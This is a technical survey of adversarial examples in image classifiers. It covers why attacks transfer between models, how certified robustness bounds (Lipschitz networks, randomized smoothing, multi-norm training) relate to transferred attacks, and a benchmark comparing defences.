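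*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments by other researchers, with replies from the original team. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran both reproduced the relabelling result. Goh suspected that the perturbations might also contain traces of visible, robust features. He found that these explain a little of the accuracy in the random version, but found no such effect in the fixed version.

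Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and showed that a network trained on them learns nothing useful about real images. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one model. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes, and they took this result as support for their explanation, because the examples without useful features were also the ones that failed to transfer.

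Eric Wallace's objection is harder to answer. He trained networks on another model's mistakes, and on its predictions for pictures from an unrelated dataset, and these networks also did well on the real test set. A trained model's wrong labels evidently carry information about what it has learned, so the new network in the relabelling experiment may also be partly copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that in all these experiments, networks learn real features from data that looks meaningless to people.

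Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside supervised learning, which trains on labelled pictures. They built a version of TinyImageNet that contained only non-robust features. Supervised learning on this version reached 64.5% of its accuracy on the original pictures, while a diffusion model reached only 14.1%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This weakens the claim that the features are simply there in the data, but it fits well with the explanation that attacks transfer because models learn the same features.

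### Interference between features

Two works from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, and the side effects add up to a large change in the feature that decides the label. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They explain the relabelling result by arguing that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. In toy networks, they found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition.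 They could not vary superposition directly in a real image classifier.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects transfer. Toy networks received numerical evidence for several classes, compressed it through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, and were trained to identify the class with the most evidence. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently in that layer, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. A correlation pattern across all classes produced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

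In these networks the best attack direction follows from the angles between class directions, so similar arrangements produce similar gradients. The experiment connects the data to gradient alignment by changing one cause at a time, which the 2019 work could not do. It is less clear how much interference matters in practice. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the classes were also arranged similarly from one training run to the next. Interference predicted how an attack affected the other classes well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Strong regularisation raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

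### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

A perturbation does not have to match the target's gradient exactly, because many directions can lead across the same decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues counted these directions. Suppose a step of length ε along the gradient raises the loss, and a fraction a of that rise would be enough to change the label. To first order, a step of length ε then succeeds in 1/a² mutually perpendicular directions, rounded down. If 15% of the rise is enough, there are 44 such directions.

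For a small network trained on MNIST, they found an average of 44 such directions per picture, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For convolutional networks, which were standard for images at the time, they found an average of only 15 directions on the surrogate, and about two of them transferred. The L2 budget of 5 was also large, enough to change each of a digit's 784 pixels by 18% of the pixel range.

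*PubDef* (2023) later checked whether adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 lie in a low-dimensional space, using 264 transferred examples for each image. For three randomly chosen images, it found some evidence that they do, mainly when the perturbations came from robust surrogates.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. Starting from a digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The target's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or farther along the same line. An attack that goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's as well. This helps explain why transfer rose steeply when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations in their experiment. An early form of adversarial training widened the gap to 0.63, still far too little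 to stop an attack with a budget of 5. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards other digits.

Some perturbations can be made without a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST and shifted each digit towards the average of the other class. This reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. All three models had learned to use the direction between the two averages, which is a property of the data.

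Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being fooled by the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues changed two central pixels in images of digits so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. Both models were easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. On unmodified digits, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the same two types of model.

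### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021), named after its training method, analyzes transfer mathematically using both gradient similarity and the shape of the loss. The attacker wants a particular wrong label and can change the input by at most ε in L2 norm. The attack transfers if both models label the original input correctly and give the altered input the attacker's label. The results assume that both models are β-smooth, meaning that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss by at most βd.

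Let s_min and s_max be the smallest and largest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. The lower bound has the form

P(transfer) ≥ C − k√(1 − s_min).

C and k depend on the models' ordinary error rates, the attack's success on the surrogate, ε, and β. Better-aligned gradients guarantee more transfer, but the guarantee weakens as β grows.

The upper bound also requires that no gradient is longer than B:

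P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + s_max)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss either model has for the attacker's label on any unaltered input. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because no single direction can be closer than half that angle to both gradients.

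Making the gradients perpendicular reduces the expression in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. When ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.1, ℓ = 5, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.2, the bound is 3.6% for parallel gradients and 3.2% for perpendicular ones. If the models are less smooth and βε² is 2.5, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 12.6%. Gradients that are perpendicular at the original image can become more closely aligned a short distance away, and the two models' boundaries may almost touch. In one MNIST experiment, a group of networks trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.0% when the training also enforced smoothness.

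The assumptions are too strong for the bounds to predict real transfer rates. A single input with parallel gradients sets s_max to 1. If the inputs include images that already belong to the attacker's class, ℓ is close to zero and the upper bound fails. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at some points, so no finite β exists.

### How attackers avoid overfitting to one surrogate

An attack that runs for many steps on one surrogate increasingly exploits that model's peculiarities. Averaging gradients over several surrogates reduces this problem. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and an independent part three times as long. The gradients of two such models have a cosine of 0.1. If the attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates, the common part stays the same while the independent parts partly cancel, and the cosine with the target's gradient rises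 to 0.18. As the number of surrogates grows, the cosine approaches 0.32 but can't exceed it, because the target's gradient still contains a part that no surrogate shares.

Attackers with only one surrogate can average its gradients over shifted, resized or noisy copies of the image. This smooths out small peaks in the loss, so the attack finds a perturbation that works over a wider region. Averaging can't remove a peculiarity that the surrogate shows on all the copies. Other methods change how the surrogate computes its gradients, or train it to have a smoother loss. Continuing past the surrogate's decision boundary until the surrogate is confidently wrong also helps, because the target's boundary may be a little farther away.

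Averaging works less well if the surrogates resemble one another more than they resemble the target. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks at once and fooled each of them at least 99.4% of the time. The same pictures fooled Swin, a transformer network, 65.3% of the time, but the original vision transformer, ViT, only 32.2%. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports a direct test that removed one family of models at a time from the surrogates. Success against targets from the missing family was 32.5% lower for one family, but only 1.2% to 7.4% lower for the other three.

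### Transfer depends on both models

The transfer rate depends on both the surrogate and the target, because the first-order formula contains the angle between their gradients. It also depends on which model is the surrogate. Swapping the two leaves the angle unchanged but replaces one model's gradient size with the other's, so attacks may transfer well from model A to model B but badly from B to A.

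This may be why researchers disagree about the best surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more transferable attacks than ordinary ones, and suggests this is because adversarially trained models rely on larger, more meaningful parts of the image. But *RobustBlack* found that defended surrogates made attacks less effective against ordinary targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. It found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

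The most direct recent evidence comes from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of classifiers that separate real pictures from AI-generated ones. Transfer depended mainly on the relationship between the surrogate, which is the detector used to craft the attack, and the target. A shared underlying architecture mattered more with one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more with another. A target that resists attacks from one surrogate may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks from a more similar one.

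## What does a certificate say about an attack built on another model?

If a transferred attack's perturbations stay inside the certified ball, the target model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy under the attack, whichever surrogate the attacker used. The target may do much better than this bound, so a model with a higher certified accuracy can still do worse against a particular transferred attack than a model with a lower one. If the attack's budget uses a different norm from the certificate, the perturbation may be many times longer than the certified radius when measured in the certificate's norm, and the bound then doesn't apply.

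### The lower bound

Suppose that a target F labels a test picture x correctly and that a sound verifier certifies x at radius ε. F then gives the correct label to every input in the ball. If an attacker computes a perturbation δ on any surrogate and keeps its size within ε, then x + δ is one of those inputs, so F labels it correctly too. This holds for every certified picture, so over a whole test set

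certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the transferred attack.

True robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which F gives the correct label everywhere in the ball. All three figures must refer to the same ball.

Mangal and colleagues prove a version for new pictures from the same source as the test set. The attacker may choose a different perturbation for each picture, possibly at random. The theorem assumes that a perturbation within ε never changes the true label. Otherwise, an attacker could turn a handwritten 3 into a real 7, and "3" would no longer be the right answer. The certified accuracy on a test set also only estimates the certified accuracy on new pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a test set of 10,000 pictures has at most a 5% chance of overstating the accuracy on new pictures by more than 1.2 percentage points.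 For 100 pictures, the margin is 12 points.

The lower bound can be far below the model's accuracy under real attacks. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces BRONet, a Lipschitz network, and compares its certified accuracy with its accuracy under AutoAttack in the same L2 balls. The medium-sized version correctly classifies 81.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

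| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

No transferred attack with an L2 budget of 108/255 can reduce this network's accuracy on these pictures below 40.4%. The 62.6% accuracy under AutoAttack is not a guaranteed minimum. Although AutoAttack runs against the target itself and is usually much stronger than a transferred attack, a transferred perturbation could still fool the network on a picture where AutoAttack failed. For 22.2% of the pictures, nobody knows whether the ball contains an adversarial example.

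Randomized smoothing weakens the bound slightly, because each certificate has a small chance α of being false. At the usual α of 0.001, a test set of 500 images has an average of at most 0.5 false certificates. On average, true robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.1 percentage points below certified accuracy.

Abstentions matter more, because a system that uses few noisy copies may abstain even inside the certified radius. Suppose σ is 0.5, 90% of a picture's noisy copies get the correct label, and the other 10% all get the same wrong label. The certified radius is then 0.64. A transferred perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the correct label's share to as little as 61%. At that share, a system that uses 100 copies gets about 61 correct votes on average but needs about 67 to return a label at α = 0.001, so it will usually abstain. With 10,000 copies, it gets about 6,100 on average and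 needs about 5,170. If abstentions count as errors, a smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack can fall below its certified accuracy unless it uses enough copies.

### Certifying the picture that arrives

Certified accuracy refers to balls around the original test pictures, but a deployed system receives only the altered picture x' and can't measure its distance from the original. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that tries to certify every picture it receives at radius ε and refuses to answer if it can't. If certification succeeds and the attacker stayed within ε, the original lies inside the certified ball around x'. The model therefore gives x' the same label as the original, although that label may still be wrong.

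An attacker can respond by moving pictures to places where the certificate fails, but a Lipschitz network also limits this. Its certified radius is proportional to the margin between the two highest scores, and a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ reduces the radius by at most ‖δ‖. A picture with a certified radius of 2ε therefore still has a radius of at least ε after a perturbation of length at most ε.

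BRONet labels at least 69.9% of the test pictures correctly under any attack with an L2 budget of 36/255. If the system must also certify each altered picture at 36/255, the guarantee falls to 55.3%, the share of pictures with a certified radius of 72/255.

### How certificates can rank models wrongly

An example with linear classifiers shows why a larger certified radius does not imply greater resistance to a given transferred attack. Each classifier has one weight for each of three inputs. It gives the correct label when its score is positive, and its score at x is 1.

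*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the distance from x to such a classifier's decision boundary in any Lp norm as the score divided by the Lq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L∞ perturbations q is 1, so the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Target B, with weights (2, 1, 1), has a certified radius of 1/4, and target C, with weights (5, −5, 1), has a certified radius of 1/11. Both radii are exact, so loose verification does not affect what follows.

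The attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on a surrogate, moving each input by ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. If the surrogate's gradient has signs s and the target has weights w, the target's score becomes 1 − ε(w · s).

| Signs of the surrogate's gradient | B's score | B fails beyond ε = | C's score | C fails beyond ε = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 | 1 − ε | 1 |
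| (+, +, −) | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1 + ε | never |
| (+, −, +) | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1 − 11ε | 0.09 |
| (+, −, −) | 1 | never | 1 − 9ε | 0.11 |

When the surrogate's signs are (+, +, +), C withstands four times the budget that B does, even though C's certified radius is much smaller. The attack lowers the first two inputs by the same amount, and the effects on C's score cancel because its weights on those inputs are 5 and −5. If the surrogate's second sign is negative, the changes to both inputs lower C's score, and C fails at a much smaller budget than B. The budget at which a transferred attack succeeds therefore depends on both models, as does the angle between their gradients for an L2 attack. But it is never below the target's certified radius, because w · s cannot exceed the sum of the absolute weights.

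On a single input, C can do better than B only at budgets above 0.25, since B can't fail at smaller ones. Over a whole test set, the model with more certified pictures can be fooled more often even at the radius used for certification, because an attack may fool it on most of its uncertified pictures and the other model on very few. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network certifies 55.8% of pictures at an L2 radius of 108/255, compared with 40.4% for the medium BRONet. A transferred attack within that radius could still fool Hu and colleagues' network more often. The certificates would rule this out only if BRONet's measured accuracy under the attack were below 55.8%.

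C's resistance in the top row is also fragile. An attacker who finds a surrogate with signs (+, −, +) can fool C with a budget of just over 0.09. One possible surrogate is an exact copy of the target, so a guarantee against every surrogate can't be stronger than a guarantee against white-box attacks. A stronger guarantee requires an assumption about which surrogates the attacker can get.

Certificates can also rank models wrongly because some networks are harder to verify than others. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images at an L2 radius of 0.1. One was adversarially trained in the L∞ norm, and the other was trained on the worst-case bound of a convex relaxation in L2. The adversarially trained network withstood all the white-box attacks on 66.7% of images, but the verifiers certified only 0.8%. The other network withstood the attacks on 55.4%, and the verifiers certified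 50.7%. Part of the adversarially trained network's lead under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy, about 73% compared with 60%. Someone choosing between the two has to decide whether better results under known attacks matter more than a much better guarantee.

### Converting between norms

Researchers who study transferred attacks on images usually set an L∞ budget, while the largest ImageNet certificates use L2. To compare the two, let d be the number of coordinates. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the sum of the squared changes is at most dε². For any perturbation,

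‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The largest L∞ ball that fits inside an L2 ball of radius r in d dimensions has radius r/√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4.

| Picture | L∞ budget | Largest L2 length it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 224 × 224 | 16/255 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 |

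| Picture | Certified L2 radius | L∞ radius it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 1 | 0.66/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 3 | 1.97/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |

On a 224 × 224 image, a transferred attack with an L∞ budget of 16/255 can have an L2 length of about 24, compared with a certified L2 radius of 1. Sign-based attacks come close to this maximum because they change nearly every coordinate by the full budget. If each change is instead drawn uniformly at random between −16/255 and 16/255, the typical L2 length is still about 14, so almost all of the L∞ ball lies outside the certified L2 ball.

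An L∞ radius of 0.66/255 is less than one step of an 8-bit file, so this converted guarantee covers no altered 8-bit picture. The original L2 certificate still covers many. An attacker can change up to 65,025 of the 150,528 colour values by one step each and stay within the certified ball, because changing that many produces a perturbation of L2 length exactly 1.

This explains how the randomized-smoothing model that Wang and colleagues attacked could have an error rate of 69.4% under the stronger attack even if every certificate was true. They used an L∞ budget of 16/255, so the perturbations could lie far outside any L2 ball that the model could certify. More samples at the same noise level would not help much, because sampling caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ. To guarantee an L∞ radius of 16/255 on such pictures, σ would have to be at least 6.4 times the whole pixel range.

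A network can resist L∞ attacks well beyond what its L2 certificates guarantee. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* also reports L∞ attacks on a larger BRONet, which certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 108/255. Converted to L∞, this guarantees at least 42.5% accuracy under any attack with a budget of about 1.95/255. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, the network's accuracy was 68.8%. At the same budget, SABR, a training method that produces L∞ certificates directly, had slightly lower accuracy under attack (65.8%) but certified far more images (62.6%).

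The ranking changes at 8/255, where AutoAttack reduced the large BRONet's accuracy to 21.0%, while a network trained with plain interval bound propagation kept 35.4% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 35.3%. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover perturbations of this size, about four times the largest radius reported for BRONet. The comparison is approximate because the figures for the L∞ methods come from earlier publications.

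### Limits on smoothing in high dimensions

The factor √d comes from starting with an L2 certificate, and using another kind of noise may not avoid it. According to *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020), Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. This turned out to be true for L1, but three theoretical papers from 2020 found strong limits for norms with p above 2.

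Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent in each coordinate and has the same variance σ² everywhere. For a broad class of such distributions, they proved that when p is above 2,

largest certifiable Lp radius ≤ cσ / d^(1/2 − 1/p),

where c depends on how often the noisy copies get each label but not on d. Gaussian noise achieves a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p₁) / d^(1/2 − 1/p), where p₁ is the probability of the winning label. Its dependence on d is therefore the best possible. On a 224 × 224 picture, the divisor is about 7 for L3, 20 for L4 and 388 for L∞. At the same σ and p₁, the certified L∞ radius on such a picture is one-seventh of the radius on a CIFAR-10 picture.

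A base classifier that uses only average brightness shows where the limit comes from. When noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added independently to 150,528 values, most of it cancels in the average, which has a standard deviation of only about 0.33/255. An attacker who raises every value by 1/255 raises the average by the same amount, about three standard deviations, which this classifier can easily detect. A smoothing certificate uses only the label probabilities, so it has to hold for every base classifier with those probabilities, including this one. The limit therefore also applies to a real image classifier with the same probabilities, even if it doesn't react to brightness at all.

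The shape of the noise also matters. Kumar and colleagues found even tighter limits for noise that is uniform between −b and b in each coordinate. The noisy copies of a picture fill a cube with sides of length 2b. If an attacker shifts every coordinate by ε, the old and new cubes share a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of their volume. When d is large, this fraction falls very fast as ε grows. For p₁ = 0.9 and the same variance as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the certified L∞ radius on a 224 × 224 picture is about 0.0015/255, compared with 0.42/255 for Gaussian noise.

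Uniform noise is the better choice against L1 attacks. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used it to certify 25% of ImageNet pictures at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 14% for the previous best method. An L1 radius of 4 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 4/150,528, or 0.007/255, so noise that gives record certificates in one norm can give almost no guarantee against attacks in another.

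Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption that the noise is independent in each coordinate. They require that, for any base classifier, the smoothed classifier keep its label within an Lp distance of ε whenever the winning label leads by more than a gap γ. For p above 2, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to ε²d^(1 − 2/p) in at least 99% of the coordinates. For L∞ attacks, the variance must grow in proportion to d, and because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually hides the picture. They conclude that certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost optimal for L∞.

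"Almost" leaves a lot of room at the sizes of real pictures. One of their theorems gives an explicit lower bound on the average squared noise per coordinate, which for L∞ is

ε²d(1 − γ) / (800γ²).

For a 224 × 224 picture with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, the noise must have a typical size of at least 0.61 times the pixel range. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 18 times the pixel range for the same guarantee. The theorem shows that both requirements grow with √d, but it doesn't rule out a distribution that needs up to 30 times less noise than a Gaussian on pictures of this size.

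Yang and colleagues object that a need for large noise is only indirect evidence that the smoothed classifier is useless. They therefore impose a weak condition on accuracy. For any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base classifier must be able to distinguish their noisy copies. Under this condition, a method that uses only the label probabilities can't certify an L∞ radius larger than a constant times 1/√d. This result holds for every noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input.

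These theorems limit what a particular kind of certificate can prove. They do not show that smoothed classifiers are vulnerable to L∞ attacks. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base classifier, and they mention an existing method that does this but runs 100 times slower. They also note that their proof covers two-class problems, so a method that makes better use of many classes might not be subject to the limits. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also looks for a way around the limits in the certification process. Interval bound propagation already avoids them because it uses the network's weights instead of treating the network as an unknown function.

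Higher resolution can also be less harmful than the formula suggests, because the formula keeps σ fixed. Doubling a picture's width and height by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies doubles √d, which would halve the L∞ radius. But the base classifier can average each block, which halves the noise, so σ can be doubled without losing any accuracy, and the L∞ radius stays the same. The limit is most severe when the extra pixels contain information the classifier needs.

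### Overlap between attacks in different norms

The conversion formulas describe the worst perturbation in each ball, and actual attacks could be less extreme. Croce and Hein measured how often an attack in one norm also stays within the budget for another. They used PGD on ordinary networks for four datasets to generate the kind of perturbations that an attacker with an undefended surrogate might transfer. For CIFAR-10, the budgets were 2 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 2/255 in L∞, and none of the three balls contained another. For the two MNIST-style datasets, the budgets were 1 in L1, 0.3 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞.

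| Norm of the attack | Also within the budget for | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L2 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 | L∞ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 | L∞ | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| L∞ | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ | L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the L∞ perturbations was inside the L2 ball, so L2 certificates at these radii would not have covered any of the L∞ attacks. The L1 results show that the volume two balls share is a poor guide to whether a certificate for one covers attacks from the other. Most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L∞ ball, but none of the L1 attacks did. An L1 attacker concentrates the change in a few pixels, which produces the unusual points where a coordinate changes by more than the L∞ radius.

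On the two MNIST-style datasets, an L∞ certificate would have covered 100% of the perturbations from L2 attacks, but that does not make it as good as an L2 certificate. An L2 certificate at radius 0.3 must also cover a change of 0.3 to a single pixel, which is outside the L∞ ball. For each network trained for provable L∞ robustness on these datasets, Croce and Hein could certify fewer than 1% of pictures in the L2 ball. The attacks they tried within that ball found relatively few errors. On MNIST, for example, the attacks fooled one of these networks on only 2.8% of pictures.

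A missing certificate in another norm can also reflect a real weakness. On German traffic signs, a network trained for L∞ certificates was certified on 63.4% of pictures at a budget of 4/255. L1 attacks with a budget of 3 reduced its accuracy to 12.2%, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary network.

Researchers who have both the original and the altered picture can measure the perturbation in the certificate's norm and compare it with the certified radius, instead of relying on the worst case. This works whichever norm the attacker used to set the budget. An L2 certificate covers a transferred L∞ example if the perturbation's L2 length is short enough, although the table suggests that this is rare at common budgets.

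### Certifying several norms at once

A network with certificates in both L1 and L∞ also has some protection in L2, because any L2 ball that fits inside the union of the two certified balls is safe. The largest such ball is small in high dimensions. With the CIFAR-10 budgets of 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L∞, its radius is only 0.037.

Croce and Hein obtain a much larger ball for classifiers that are linear around x. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If the L1 and L∞ balls both lie on one side of it, so does every point on a straight line between them. The safe region is therefore the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex shape that contains both. The largest L2 ball inside it has a radius of about

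√(ε₁ε∞),

which is 0.125 for the CIFAR-10 budgets. This radius does not depend on d.

ReLU networks consist of many linear pieces, so the argument holds only within the piece around x. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes both the edges of the piece and the decision boundaries away from each training picture. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had certificates in all three balls for 35.4% of the test pictures. None of the other networks they trained, including those designed for provable robustness in a single norm, exceeded 2%. Clean accuracy fell to 53.0%, from 76.7% with ordinary training.

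Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, use larger L∞ and L2 budgets. Their method, CURE, builds on SABR, which first searches for an adversarial example and then applies interval bounds to a small box around it. CURE does this for both L2 and L∞ and trains on whichever gives the larger loss. Another loss term makes the network's score bounds similar in the two norms for images it can already certify, so that improving certified robustness in one norm reduces it less in the other. CURE can train a network from scratch or fine-tune one that already has L∞ certificates.

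| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| L2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

All columns except clean accuracy show certified accuracy. Compared with L∞ training alone, the version trained from scratch loses only about two points each of clean accuracy and L∞ certified accuracy, and it raises certified accuracy in all three balls from 3.5% to 26.3%. Fine-tuning adds another three points but lowers clean accuracy by nine. Both versions have much lower certified accuracy in L2 and L1 than L2 training alone.

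On TinyImageNet, at the smaller budgets of 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255, Jiang and colleagues got the best result from a simpler variant of their method. It split each training batch at random, used one half for L∞ training and the other for L2, and left out the term that aligns the bounds. The resulting network was certified in all three balls for 23.5% of images, compared with 22.4% for the full method trained from scratch and 12.9% for L∞ training alone. The image experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network and did not test multi-norm certificates on full-size ImageNet, where the differences between norms are largest.

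## How do certified models fare against transferred attacks?

Tests of certified models against transferred attacks mostly use randomized smoothing. The largest set of results comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions. Most attacks had little effect on their smoothed model, but under the two strongest, it mislabelled most of the pictures and made more errors than an adversarially trained model.

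### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark uses 1,000 images similar to those in ImageNet, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Attackers could change each colour value by up to 16/255. The attacks in the table are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. All start from a ResNet-50 surrogate, which DRA first retrains.

VGG-16 and ViT have no defence. DiffPure adds noise to each picture and removes it with a diffusion model before classifying the result. The adversarially trained model learned from examples made with a fast one-step attack, and the smoothed model uses Cohen and colleagues' method. The figures are the percentages of pictures that each model mislabelled.

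| Attack | What it does | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure | Adversarially trained | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeats small fast-gradient-sign steps | 36.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 26.2 |
| P2FA | Disturbs important internal features of the surrogate | 97.9 | 43.7 | 22.2 | 43.9 | 32.2 |
| PI-FGSM | Spreads the perturbation over neighbouring pixels | 74.9 | 16.3 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 35.0 |
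| MFI | Mixes in fine detail from other pictures when computing gradients | 84.6 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 44.7 |
| OPS | Combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies | 98.8 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 60.9 | 69.4 |
| DRA | Retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures | 96.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 85.7 |

OPS and DRA are the only untargeted attacks in the benchmark that raised the smoothed model's error rate above 45%. They are also the only ones that caused it to make more errors than the adversarially trained model. The differences of 8.5 and 14.9 points are too large to be sampling error on 1,000 pictures. Under DRA, the smoothed model also made more errors than ViT, which has no defence.

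None of this contradicts a certificate, because an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows perturbations with far larger L2 norms than the smoothed model could certify. The benchmark therefore tests smoothing as an empirical defence. The choice of norm also favours the adversarially trained model if it was trained on L∞-bounded examples, as is usual.

### Errors that the attack did not cause

Wang and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they include images that a model would have mislabelled without an attack. ViT, with an error rate of 7.5%, therefore appears more robust under I-FGSM than either the smoothed or the adversarially trained model, because it makes few mistakes without an attack and a weak attack adds few more.

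The benchmark does not report the defences' error rates on unaltered pictures. A transferred attack seldom corrects a mistake, so a model's clean error is probably no higher than its lowest error rate under any attack, which is 26.2% for the smoothed model and 38.4% for the adversarially trained one.

If these were the clean error rates, OPS fooled the smoothed model on 59% of the pictures it would otherwise have labelled correctly, and DRA fooled it on 81%. For the adversarially trained model, the figures are 37% and 53%. Under MFI, the smoothed model has the lower total error, but by the same estimate the attack fooled it on 25% of the pictures it would have labelled correctly, compared with 18% for the adversarially trained model. The smoothed model's lead under most attacks therefore seems to come from making fewer mistakes on clean pictures.

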